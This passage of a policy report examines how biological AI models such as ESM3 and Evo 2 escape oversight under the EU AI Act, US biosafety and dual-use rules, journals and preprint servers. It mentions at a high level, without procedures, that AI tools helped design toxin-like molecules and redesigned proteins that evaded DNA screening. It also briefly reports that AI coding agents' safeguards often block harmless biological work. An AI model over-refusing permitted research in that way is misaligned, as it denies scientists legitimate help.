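Qureshi and colleagues believe that ESM3 at least passes the computing part of the guidelines' test. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. These numbers do not fit together. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

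6 × parameters × tokens processed

For the smallest version, this gives 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10²¹. The model would have had to go through all the data about 165 times to reach the stated total of 1.07 × 10²⁴. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, the same formula gives 4.5 × 10²³, and two or three passes would bring it close to that total. The published figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version.

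The mistake matters because only the smallest version has open weights. By this estimate, it reaches about a fifteenth of the 10²³ mark, so it would fail both parts of the guidelines' test. The middle, 7-billion-parameter version would probably fall short of the mark too. Only the largest version would clearly pass the computing part, and EvolutionaryScale kept that version's weights private and filtered requests to it.

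ESM3 was also trained with fewer than the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But it would first have to show that ESM3 is general-purpose, and then that its capabilities have a high impact. The Act measures impact against the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 outperforms them at protein design but at little else.

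To show that the risk is serious, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the initial intention to the release. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier: designing, building, learning from tests and preparing a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that nobody has validated them by measurement. Their scheme also gives little space to obtaining materials and a laboratory, which remain large obstacles. The analysis is a reason to test ESM3, but weak evidence for a designation that the provider could challenge in court.

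They suggest four remedies:

- designate ESM3 under the existing text, the fastest option;
- revise the guidelines to drop the language requirement or recognise generality within a field, which the Commission can do alone;
- amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose;
- use other laws, for example by adding biological models to the EU's list of controlled dual-use exports.

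Amending the Act would be slow, but it is the only one of these options that fixes the underlying problem, which is that the Act regulates dangerous models only if they have broad capabilities. Designating ESM3 as general-purpose would stretch the term, and the same dispute would arise over the next model. A model that only predicted immune escape could never qualify as general-purpose, however accurate it was.

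Two other provisions would limit the effect of a change of status. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This might cover a university's genome model, but ESM3 is harder to exempt because it has commercial licences. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time the open version of ESM3 will have been available for about three years.

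### Biological training runs against the thresholds

Epoch AI found training compute estimates for only a small subset of the biological models it catalogued. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁴ operations, and a run at the top of that range would cost several million dollars or more. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter per letter, a common rule of thumb, its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 46 times that.

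| Threshold | Where it appears | A biological run of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2023 US order, for biological sequence models (revoked); EU guidelines, together with generating language | Ten times above |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | One-tenth of the way there |
| 10²⁶ | 2023 US order, for other models (revoked); California law | One-hundredth of the way there |

Of these, only the revoked biological threshold would have covered the largest biological models based on computing power alone, and it would still have excluded most biological models. If the university group's virus model had 150 million parameters and processed 10 billion tokens (both invented figures), its training would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/11,000 of the lowest threshold in the table.

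Lowering the threshold enough to include this model would bring in hundreds of harmless ones. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. A small model trained on measurements of dangerous viruses could be more worrying than a huge one trained on soil bacteria. Fine-tuning makes computing power an even less reliable measure of risk, since further training on 110 viruses restored some of Evo 2's weakened abilities while adding almost nothing to the total computing power used to train it.

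Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger for review. Developers can calculate it before training, and nobody has to run a dangerous test to see whether a model exceeds the threshold. A developer that can afford a run of 10²⁴ operations can probably afford a review too. Computing power would make sense as one trigger among several, alongside the type of data and the tasks the model performs.

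### The case against a veto

Giving an official the power to stop releases would have drawbacks, including delay. If each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database had waited 30 days for approval, the delays would have totaled about 98 years. Some of those models help with drugs and vaccines, and a month could matter a great deal during an outbreak. Precautions already hinder legitimate science; researchers told Teran that the safeguards on AI coding agents often block harmless biological work.

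A delay may also benefit the developer more than the public. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that a pause can become a "moat" that protects the company holding the model and the partners it admits. University groups, which usually release their work openly, could lose access to advanced models while well-connected firms keep it.

A national veto could also push the work elsewhere. The United States and China together produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, so neither could control the field alone. Of the 865 models with developer information, 249 were international collaborations. If one country blocked such a model, a partner in another might still release it. Teran reports that technology has been hard to contain within borders and that US controls on hardware exports have had limited effect on the pace of AI development abroad.

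The evidence of present danger is also weak. Peppin and colleagues found the research on biological risk too immature to justify mandatory assessments that lack a sound method. In spring 2026, Teran described progress in biological models as incremental and noted that foundation models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations. Experts also told her that the field had produced many evaluations without agreeing on red lines. The lack of agreement is a serious problem for a veto, because the official using it would be imposing a private judgement on everyone else.

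Supporters of review can reply that few models need it. Hanke and colleagues think most biological models pose no substantial risk, and only 13 of the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index fell in its highest band. Holding those 13 for 30 days each would total about 13 months of delay instead of 98 years. The index covered a selected group, so the number of models that need review is unknown, but it could be several times 13 and still be a small part of the field.

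Those few models are hard to find before release. An official who hears only about models that developers consider dangerous depends on the same self-review that the veto is supposed to correct. Developers would therefore have to notify officials about many more models than officials could delay. Most developers might only need to answer a few questions, such as whether they trained on measurements of viruses that infect humans or whether the model predicts immune escape. Only the models that raised concern would have to wait.

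A short delay also needs less evidence than a ban. If a reviewer wrongly holds a harmless model for a month, the developer can still release it afterwards, but nobody can recall open weights released by mistake. This argument works only if the delay ends. The American AI Security Act would help ensure that by letting a developer proceed when the government misses its deadline, but this rule would also let a dangerous model through if an understaffed agency could not finish its review in time.

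Reviewing fewer models does little to answer the objection about other countries. A veto would delay foreign groups most when a model depends on rare data or an expensive training run that they could not quickly reproduce. It would delay them much less for a small model trained on public genomes, because a competent laboratory abroad could build it from the published method.

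## Why institutional biosafety committees rarely review biological AI models

Many universities have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the institution's laboratory work with engineered genetic material and must approve it before it begins. Universities also build most biological AI models, but these committees rarely review the models because US rules give them authority over physical material, and training a model involves none.

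### A laboratory proposal before the committee

Suppose the university group with the virus model still has to engineer its viral variants and measure how well they infect human cells. Because the university receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it must follow the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. At institutions that NIH supports, the guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made chemically (NIH, 2026). The group's engineered variants fit that description.

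The principal investigator makes the first risk assessment. This includes working out how much physical and biological containment the experiment needs (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026, *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*). Physical containment covers equipment such as safety cabinets, and biological containment covers measures such as using a weakened virus.

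The committee then makes its own assessment. It has at least five members, who together must be able to identify risks to laboratory staff, the public and the environment. At least two members represent the surrounding community and must have no other connection with the institution. The members examine the laboratory, the protective equipment, the staff's training and the plans for handling spills.

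The committee's power comes from reviewing work before it starts. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety*, for example, requires scientists to register such work and get the committee's approval before beginning it. A committee can withhold approval until the investigator changes the plan, or refuse it altogether, but it needs NIH's permission to lower a project's containment level. Institutions must also post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

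This process avoids several weaknesses of self-review. The group cannot skip the review, choose its reviewers or start work before hearing the result, and outsiders can read a record of the meeting. PST's developers, by comparison, consulted experts voluntarily and did not name them.

### Where the model drops out

Training the model on the measurements requires only computers and data, so the group has nothing to register. The committee that approved the experiment considered whether a variant could infect a technician or escape from the laboratory. It had no duty to consider what a model trained on the results could predict, and the group can publish the weights without telling the committee. A group that trained a similar model only on public viral genomes would never have dealt with a committee.

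If scientists at another NIH-supported university later wanted to make a virus that the model had helped design, they would need approval from their own committee because they would be working with synthetic genetic material. That review could prevent an accident in their laboratory, but it would not cover users outside such institutions, who are the more likely source of deliberate misuse.

NIH is replacing the guidelines, but its draft would not close this gap. The agency began an initiative to modernise biosafety oversight in September 2025 and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. The draft, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the rules from engineered genetic material to other biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. But it would cover only research "in laboratory settings", which it defines as work inside facilities with a biosafety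 level, and a university's computing cluster doesn't have one.

The draft's definition of a "novel agent" does mention AI, giving organisms created with its help as an example. If the federal biosafety handbook has no containment recommendation for a novel agent, both NIH and the local committee must approve the work. A virus designed by a model could therefore get a stricter review than an ordinary engineered virus, but only when someone proposes to make it.

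The draft's method for assessing such an organism may also work poorly for AI designs. Reviewers must consider which organisms its sequences came from, how dangerous those organisms are and what each sequence did in them. They start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. This is sensible for a virus assembled from parts of known viruses, but it gives reviewers less information about an AI-designed protein with no close natural relative.

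NIH accepted comments until 19 October and asked specifically about "inadvertent gaps in oversight", so the final policy could still address models. That policy would take effect six months after publication, so the old guidelines still applied in December 2026.

### Dual-use rules from 2024 to 2026

Biosafety committees deal mainly with accidents. The US government's separate rules for dual-use research are more relevant to concerns about biological models because they cover results that someone could misuse.

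The U.S. Government's 2024 dual-use policy, from which Pannu and colleagues took the experiments behind their list of capabilities, included a section on "in silico" (computer-run) models. The section appeared under the heading "Voluntary Guidance" in a chapter on research outside the policy's scope, so developers did not have to follow it.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order superseded the policy's planned implementation, as Zhang (2026) notes in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*. It also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, pending new rules.

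The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. NIH announced it on 28 July in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research with a biological agent falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect and helping it defeat immunity or a vaccine.

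Several of these outcomes match the capabilities of concern that experts want developers to test for. But the policy's definition covers only work "with a biological agent", such as a microbe, infectious material or a component of either, so it excludes a model's prediction about a virus.

The U.S. Government's policy applies to any proposal to make or modify an agent that meets its definition, even if the agent was designed on a computer. Purely computational research, including building models or using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are countries, foreign institutions and individuals that the government will list. The only other provision on AI requires the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's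 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) took its headline from this provision, but the policy gives the group no power to examine a model or delay its release.

Research that is "not prohibited" is not entirely exempt from the policy. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and a principal investigator who applies for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous research. The university group would therefore have to make this statement even for a project that only trained a model. It could truthfully answer no, however accurately the model predicted immune escape, because the project would involve no biological agent.

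The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work rather than on what the model can do. An enzyme model built partly at a listed foreign institute could lose its federal funding, while a domestic group could use federal money to build a model that predicts which viral mutations defeat a vaccine.

### Who must comply and who decides

The 2026 policy binds principal investigators who receive or seek federal money for life sciences research, the institutions that receive such money, and the agencies that provide it. An institution without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may affect its eligibility for federal money later. The policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research at all US organisations would require legislation.

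A proposal that might lead to one of the seven outcomes goes through several hands:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the project meets the definition and attests to the answer.
2. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
3. If the project is potentially dangerous, the investigator works with an institutional review entity on a risk–benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. This new body needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
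4. A single federal review body, independent of the investigator and institution, studies these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency that would fund the project makes the decision.

The review entity is separate from the biosafety committee, though the government encourages institutions to include committee members and local residents in it. Institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up a review entity.

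The process still starts with a form of self-review. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) observes that the policy puts responsibility directly on the principal investigator. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of investigators' negative answers each year, and an institution can lose its life sciences funding for up to five years over a false one. For a modelling project, however, an auditor would mainly confirm that nobody planned to handle a biological agent.

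The policy could affect a model only through related laboratory work. The group's laboratory measurements might count as potentially dangerous research, because they involve variants that could change which hosts the virus infects. The risk-reduction plan for such a project can include cybersecurity and limits on sharing information. If the same grant paid for the experiments and the model, reviewers could plausibly require restricted access to the model as part of the plan. A group that trained an equally capable model on published data would not face this requirement.

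The table shows how the rules apply to the stages of the group's work if the group has both NIH and other federal life sciences funding.

| Stage | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH policy | 2026 dual-use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and testing virus variants | Committee approval | Committee approval | Federal review if potentially dangerous; no federal funding if dangerous |
| Training the model and releasing its weights | No review | No review | Not prohibited unless an entity of concern takes part |
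| Making a virus that the model designed | Committee approval | Committee approval, plus NIH approval for some novel agents | Federal review if potentially dangerous; no federal funding if dangerous |

Another policy, released on 5 November 2026, follows the same pattern. It will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

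There is a reasonable case for concentrating on physical work. Checking designs when someone tries to make them can catch dangerous ones from any model, including foreign models and those already released. It also spares developers from review when their models never lead to a dangerous experiment, as is true of many. But safety then depends entirely on those checks, and the Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools fail to detect. If the checks prove inadequate, the government can improve them, but it cannot recall model weights that have been openly released.

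### Expertise, workload and review forms

Even if the rules changed, it is unclear how well committees could review a model, and the evidence about their expertise is mostly indirect. In a letter to NIH, ABSA International (2026), the leading association for biosafety professionals, said its members include biosafety officers, committee members, laboratory safety staff, researchers, veterinarians and regulatory specialists, and described their work as supporting research with biological materials. Some of them may well understand machine learning, but their profession does not train them in it.

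The draft NIH policy would not require committees to have computing expertise either, although it would require specialists in animal containment or environmental risk for certain projects. The policy also lists more than a dozen fields that members of the new federal review body should cover, including cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. Machine learning is not on the list, although the body may add other fields.

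Data on workload and cost are also scarce. Hosseini and colleagues found cost estimates for committees that review research on human participants, including a 2023 report of annual budgets between about $295,000 and $2.5 million. Comparable figures for biosafety committees were not readily available, and only anecdotal evidence suggests similar costs. Members of all such committees spend considerable time reading applications, and funding for oversight is falling in several countries, including the United States.

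NIH's draft could increase or reduce committees' workload. Currently, a committee cannot delegate a review to one member or a small group. The draft would allow this for several kinds of lower-risk research, but it would also give committees more types of biohazard to oversee.

The best evidence on what reviewers ask comes from *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026), which examined African continental frameworks and national laws, policies and review guidance from countries including South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia. None of these documents explicitly required scientists to disclose using AI to design a biological sequence or plan an experiment. Committees typically assess the organism, the staff's qualifications and the safety procedures, so a reviewer might never learn that an AI model had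 chosen the mutations.

Newer laws did not necessarily solve the problem. Nigeria amended its biosafety law in 2019 to cover gene editing and synthetic biology explicitly, and Masisi and colleagues consider it among the most progressive. Yet they found no requirement there to disclose AI-assisted design. The countries' AI strategies cover privacy, fairness and economic growth, but not models that can design biological sequences. A biological AI model can therefore fall outside the rules of both biosafety officials and AI officials.

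The study by Masisi and colleagues is limited because they chose documents for relevance instead of sampling systematically, and analysed written rules, not committee meetings. Reviewers may ask about AI even when no form requires it. The findings also cannot show how often US committees ask about AI, though the US rules have the same focus on organisms and containment.

### Extending the committees to AI models

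Masisi and colleagues want institutions to cover AI in their existing biosafety reviews, partly by requiring scientists to report how they used it. Reporting would take little effort and would help a committee judge an experiment. For instance, a scientist might disclose that a model had proposed a viral protein unlike any in nature, which would be a reason for more caution about containment. But the rule would apply to people who use models in the laboratory, so a developer who trained a model and put it online would still have nothing to report.

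Reviewing the models themselves would be a larger change, but committees have advantages for it. They already exist at many of the universities that build models, they include people from outside the institution, and investigators are used to needing their approval. The draft NIH policy would bar members from reviewing projects in which they take part or have a financial interest. It would also let institutions give their committees duties beyond the policy's scope, so a university could add review of AI models without waiting for NIH.

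The timing of committee review could also be useful. Committees review experiments before they begin, which for a model would mean before training, when developers can still easily exclude data. One early review would not be enough, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained. The draft already requires scientists to return to the committee when a change to an approved project could affect its safety, and a university could treat the release of a model's weights as such a change.

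Under the draft, a risk assessment estimates how likely an accidental exposure or escape is and how much harm it would do. The usual remedies are better equipment, stricter procedures and a higher containment level. These do not reduce the risk from a model file that anyone can download. To review a model, committees would have to learn to judge who might misuse it and how much it would add to what existing tools can do. Specialists have found that judgement hard to standardise.

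Outside consultants could supply some of the missing knowledge, and the draft allows committees to use them. But few people are experts in both AI and biosecurity, and committees would have little chance to develop the skill themselves. The models in Epoch AI's database come to only a few per committee, and only a minority would raise serious concerns, so a committee might see one worrying model every few years. Inexperience may therefore be a bigger obstacle than workload, as long as developers can clear harmless models with a short form.

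Local judgement is another problem. Hosseini and colleagues note that a safety plan that suits one institution may be inappropriate at another because their facilities, funding and tolerance for risk differ. This is a good reason to assess laboratory work locally, but local assessment makes much less sense for open weights. If two universities had built a model together, approval from the more permissive committee could be enough to release it to everyone.

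The committee also belongs to the developer's institution. Its members may have no personal stake in a model, but the university that appoints them gains prestige and grants from a successful release. Two outside members on a committee of five are a minority, and their role is to represent the local community. A downloadable model poses no more danger to that community than to people on another continent. Public minutes would help outsiders notice a lenient decision, but probably after the model's release.

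A startup that only trains models and takes no NIH money has no duty to set up a committee. It could hire one, since the draft recognises committees run by outside organisations. But it would be paying its own reviewers, and if they refused to approve the model, the company could release it anyway because it has no NIH funding to lose.

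## Why journals rarely stop or change a release

Journal editors often learn about biological AI models that a biosafety committee may never hear about, because university developers usually want to publish a paper about their work. An editor who is worried about misuse can ask a biosecurity specialist to review the paper, and can also request changes, withhold some of the detail or reject it. Editors seldom withhold detail or reject a paper over such worries. The developer may also have put the model's weights online months before the editor decides.

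### What editors do with worrying papers

In April 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on sharing computational biology research that could be misused. *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), part of the workshop's proceedings, describes two cases that show how much depends on the individual editor. Barbara Jasny, then an editor at *Science*, received a paper on gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. She had no specific policy to follow, so she consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal published. An editor at *Nature* weighed the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided against any limits.

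Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the workshop, said journals normally expect authors to share their data and code but decide on biosecurity exceptions case by case. Editors consult several experts in borderline cases. She added that journals "don't really have a good general solution".

The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several journals, has a standing committee that gives dual-use papers an extra review. The society set up the committee after a 2011 dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between ferrets. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025).

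The bird flu dispute also shows how hard it is to withhold detail. The US government's biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving out information about the mutations, but a World Health Organization (WHO) panel favoured full publication, and the journals did not follow the board's initial advice. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes similar decisions to publish papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and synthesising horsepox.

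*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that one reason is a 1985 US directive that treats fundamental research as either open or classified, which leaves little room for redacted papers. According to the same article, editors have almost always published papers that might need redacting in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety and security measures, and often added an editorial on the work's scientific value.

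### How many journals have a policy

Around 2011, David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life sciences journals, and 155 replied. Of these, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. Another apparently thought a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

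Hurst and Bobier later examined leading journals and found relevant policies at roughly half of those in the life sciences, but at only 22% of those in AI. The increase since Resnik's survey may be partly because his team sampled journals at random, while Hurst and Bobier looked at the most prominent ones. The difference between the two fields matters more here because the developer of a biological model can often choose which kind of journal to submit to.

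A journal can have a policy without its editors using it to reject papers. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* reports that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Editors may be too lenient, or few papers may deserve rejection. Most of the journals in Resnik's survey had either not reviewed a dual-use paper in five years or not recognised one.

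Publishers also disagree on what to look for. On 30 September 2025, the WHO met major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare their methods, which included author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They discussed several challenges, including differing definitions of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

### Evo 2's year in peer review

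Arc posted the Evo 2 paper as a preprint, before peer review, on 19 February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). It shared the model's code, training data and weights at the same time. *Nature* published the paper on 4 March 2026, the date of the press release *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026). Anyone could therefore download the model 378 days before the journal published the paper.

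By the day of publication, Arc Institute had counted more than 100,000 downloads of the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in addition to those from GitHub. People had also downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times. Other scientists had already fine-tuned the weights on viruses that infect humans.

The early release also let users send feedback that helped the developers refine the tool while the paper was in review, according to Stanford Report. But it left the journal with little influence over the model. The table compares what each editorial choice can achieve for a laboratory paper not yet seen outside the journal and for a model that is already public.

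| Editor's choice | Unpublished laboratory paper | Model with weights already online |
|---|---|---|
| Consult a biosecurity specialist | Advice can affect what becomes public | Advice can affect the paper, and perhaps the next version of the model |
| Request changes | Authors can remove risky detail | Authors can report more tests, but the released weights stay the same |
| Withhold detail | Readers do not see the method | The preprint, code and weights still reveal it |
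| Reject the paper | Delays publication, unless another journal accepts it | The paper lacks the journal's endorsement, but people can keep using the model |

Asking Arc to take down the weights would not have removed existing copies and might have increased interest in them. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics, computer science and AI, told the workshop that removing risky material can draw attention to it, so leaving it online is sometimes safer.

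Editors would have more influence if developers kept the weights private until a journal accepted the paper. Anthony Gitter, one of PST's developers, told the workshop that in traditional publishing the model typically comes out with the final paper. Developers who post preprints can release a model at any stage, and some skip the paper and put the model on their own website, according to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025).

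If models were again released only after peer review, a harmless model could wait a year, and reviewers without biosecurity expertise might still approve a dangerous one. Some proposals would instead set a fixed period for outside testing before release.

### What preprint servers and conferences check

Preprint servers are better placed than journals to catch problems early, because developers often post a preprint when they release the model. The biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material and review the most worrying ones further. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said at the workshop that the servers evaluate submissions much less strictly than clinical journals do. He wanted more resources and a way of "knowing what is something we should worry about".

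arXiv received about 20,000 papers a month at the time and published them without peer review. It uses AI to look for worrying research, but Sigurðsson thought it probably had fewer resources than the large teams that might be searching its papers for something to exploit.

These checks also apply only to the paper, not the model. If bioRxiv had refused the Evo 2 preprint, Arc could still have put the weights on GitHub.

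Machine learning conferences rely mainly on authors to review their own work. The workshop's participants suggested checklists for papers, and the proceedings cite the one used by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors use it to report whether they discuss possible harms and, if a model has a high risk of misuse, whether they describe safeguards for its release. Filling it in may prompt a developer to consider misuse for the first time.

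The publishing process can fail even when reviewers notice a danger. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, told the workshop that he and his colleagues had used their AI model to design molecules resembling known toxins such as the nerve agent VX. Their article about the exercise went online by mistake, despite reviews and attempts to censor the text, and stayed freely available for a month. People who wanted to use the technology for harm later contacted Ekins, who refused to help. He had received no training in dual-use research and said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

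### The bacteriophage genomes in *Science*

The work on bacteriophages that Arc's scientists designed with Evo models followed a similar timeline to Evo 2. The scientists further trained the models on a well-studied phage called ΦX174 and about 15,000 of its relatives. The models then generated about 700,000 candidate genomes, and the scientists tested 285 of them, according to The New York Times (2026). They posted their preprint on 17 September 2025, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. *Science* published the paper on 6 August 2026, almost 11 months later.

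Alongside the paper, the journal printed a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. They wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with generative AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not." They also argued that nobody should use this approach to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

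The commentary criticized governments and scientific institutions more than it criticized the paper. Hanke told The New York Times that the developers' decision to exclude human viruses was commendable because "they don't get any guidance from anywhere". Scientific American reports that the paper's authors had themselves called for better biosecurity.

Publishing a warning alongside a paper is a change from the older habit of adding an editorial about its benefits. The warning may persuade other scientists not to try the method on more dangerous viruses, and it drew a large audience's attention to the lack of rules. It could not keep the method secret, because the preprint had already described it.

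### Managed access for the synthesis screening study

A 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues shows what a journal can do when authors withhold sensitive material. Scientists at Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience used AI tools to redesign proteins and found that some software for screening DNA orders no longer recognised them. Hanke and colleagues note that developers could patch the software and that redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests.

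The general finding helps companies improve their screening, but the details of what evaded it could help an attacker. The published paper therefore described the weakness but kept the sensitive details under managed access, so that scientists with a legitimate reason could ask to examine them.

The review that made this possible began well before *Science* published the paper. At the April 2025 workshop, James Diggans of Twist said that the team had already released a report on the work, but only after long discussions about the risks. Reviewers had disagreed widely because their tolerance for risk differed. Authors in such reviews keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence. A different choice of reviewers could therefore have changed what the paper included.

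The outside experts EvolutionaryScale consulted about ESM3 reached agreement fairly quickly. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale thought this instruction might explain the consensus. A journal that consults security reviewers would therefore need to decide what they should consider, as well as whom to ask.

The arrangement for the Wittmann paper would be hard to repeat for most models. Wittmann and colleagues were able to separate the sensitive details from the main finding before publication. With an open-weight model, scientists want the same weights that an attacker could misuse. A developer could offer managed access to the weights instead, but only before releasing them. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that managed-access systems are expensive and that academics and small startups could not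 pay for them alone.

### The National Academies workshop on acting earlier

The workshop took place six weeks after the release of Evo 2. The National Academies organised it because the 2024 US dual-use policy had called for voluntary guidance on computational research, according to the proceedings, *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025). The workshop produced no formal recommendations, and the proceedings record the views of individual participants.

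The people with editorial experience largely agreed on timing, however. Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late" to stop dangerous work, partly because authors can try one journal after another. Vinson said risk assessment and access controls must come before submission. Sever wanted them to begin before a paper even reaches a preprint server, ideally when scientists talk with their funders. Editors have an interest in leaving risk review to others, but they also know best how little they can change once a paper arrives.

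Participants suggested a tiered system in which most projects would pass quickly and a few would receive a deeper review. A developer might answer questions such as whether the model could increase a pathogen's virulence, and a "yes" would trigger the deeper review. Participants also discussed registering computational projects before work starts, so that risks would be assessed before there was a model to release.

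They were less sure who should run such a system. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository whose staff check every submission for sensitive material, did not want to make scientists responsible for the system. Others thought developers should take more responsibility because they know their models best. Imperiale agreed that developers are experts in their own work but said they often fail to see its risks.

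Hanke and colleagues also argue that it is fairer to tell developers what they must do when a project begins than to impose strict conditions once the model is finished. For example, a group that first heard about a data exclusion requirement from a journal might have to retrain its model or abandon the paper.

### Whether a required risk statement would help

Journals could still influence developers without rejecting any papers. Scientists need publications to advance their careers, so requiring a risk statement with every model would give developers a reason to assess the risk before submitting. Many journals already require authors to deposit genetic sequences in a public database such as GenBank, and biologists are used to complying. Few biological models have a published risk assessment, so even a modest requirement could greatly increase the number.

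Requiring authors to report on risk might not do much to improve the quality of developers' risk reviews. If a journal asked only for "a statement on risk", many authors would probably write a reassuring paragraph, as the developers of the LV models did. Journals would do better to ask what the authors tested, who reviewed the results, what threshold they set and whether all this happened before the release. An editor with no biosecurity training could check that the authors had answered each question, but couldn't judge whether the risk was acceptable.

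The question about timing could be particularly useful. An editor cannot reverse a release that came before the assessment, but can require the authors to disclose that order in the paper. Developers who know they will have to disclose it might assess their models earlier next time.

Participants in the workshop's discussions doubted that extra requirements at publication would be enough. An author who disliked one journal's form could submit to another journal, unless publishers adopted a common form, and a company that only posts its models online would never be asked to fill one in. Requiring the statement at the preprint stage would solve part of the timing problem. Gibson suggested that scientists could register a risk analysis with a preprint server, their institution or their funder and receive academic credit for it. For Evo 2, a statement on the preprint server would have been public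 on the day of the release instead of a year later. The sites that host model weights would also have to ask for a statement in order to reach developers who never write a paper.

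## Proposals for review by independent evaluators

A risk statement filed with a preprint is still the developer's own account. Several proposals would have an outsider test the model before release. They differ on five choices that the university group with the virus model would also face if it wanted an outside test.

- Who selects and pays the evaluator? If the group does both, it can pick someone lenient, and the evaluator may hope for more work.
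- What access does the evaluator get? Someone who can only send queries to a server cannot find out what the model does after fine-tuning.
- Who sets the scope? If the group asks only how well the model ranks variants of a harmless virus, it will learn little about dangerous ones.
- Who may publish the findings? If only the group can, readers may never hear about a bad result.
- Must the group act on the findings? If not, it can receive a worrying report and put the weights online the same day.

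Companies that build large language models usually keep some of these choices for themselves. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks, writes in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often define the scope of outside tests and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. The Frontier Model Forum's report on its member companies' practices (2025) says that internal teams do the main risk assessments and that outside assessments may supplement them "in appropriate contexts".

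Paying an evaluator is hard to separate from choosing one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, because charitable money is unpredictable and insufficient. No company would then pay its own evaluator directly, but the companies together would still fund their evaluators. The plan also does little for biological models, since most come from universities, which have no comparable pool of money.

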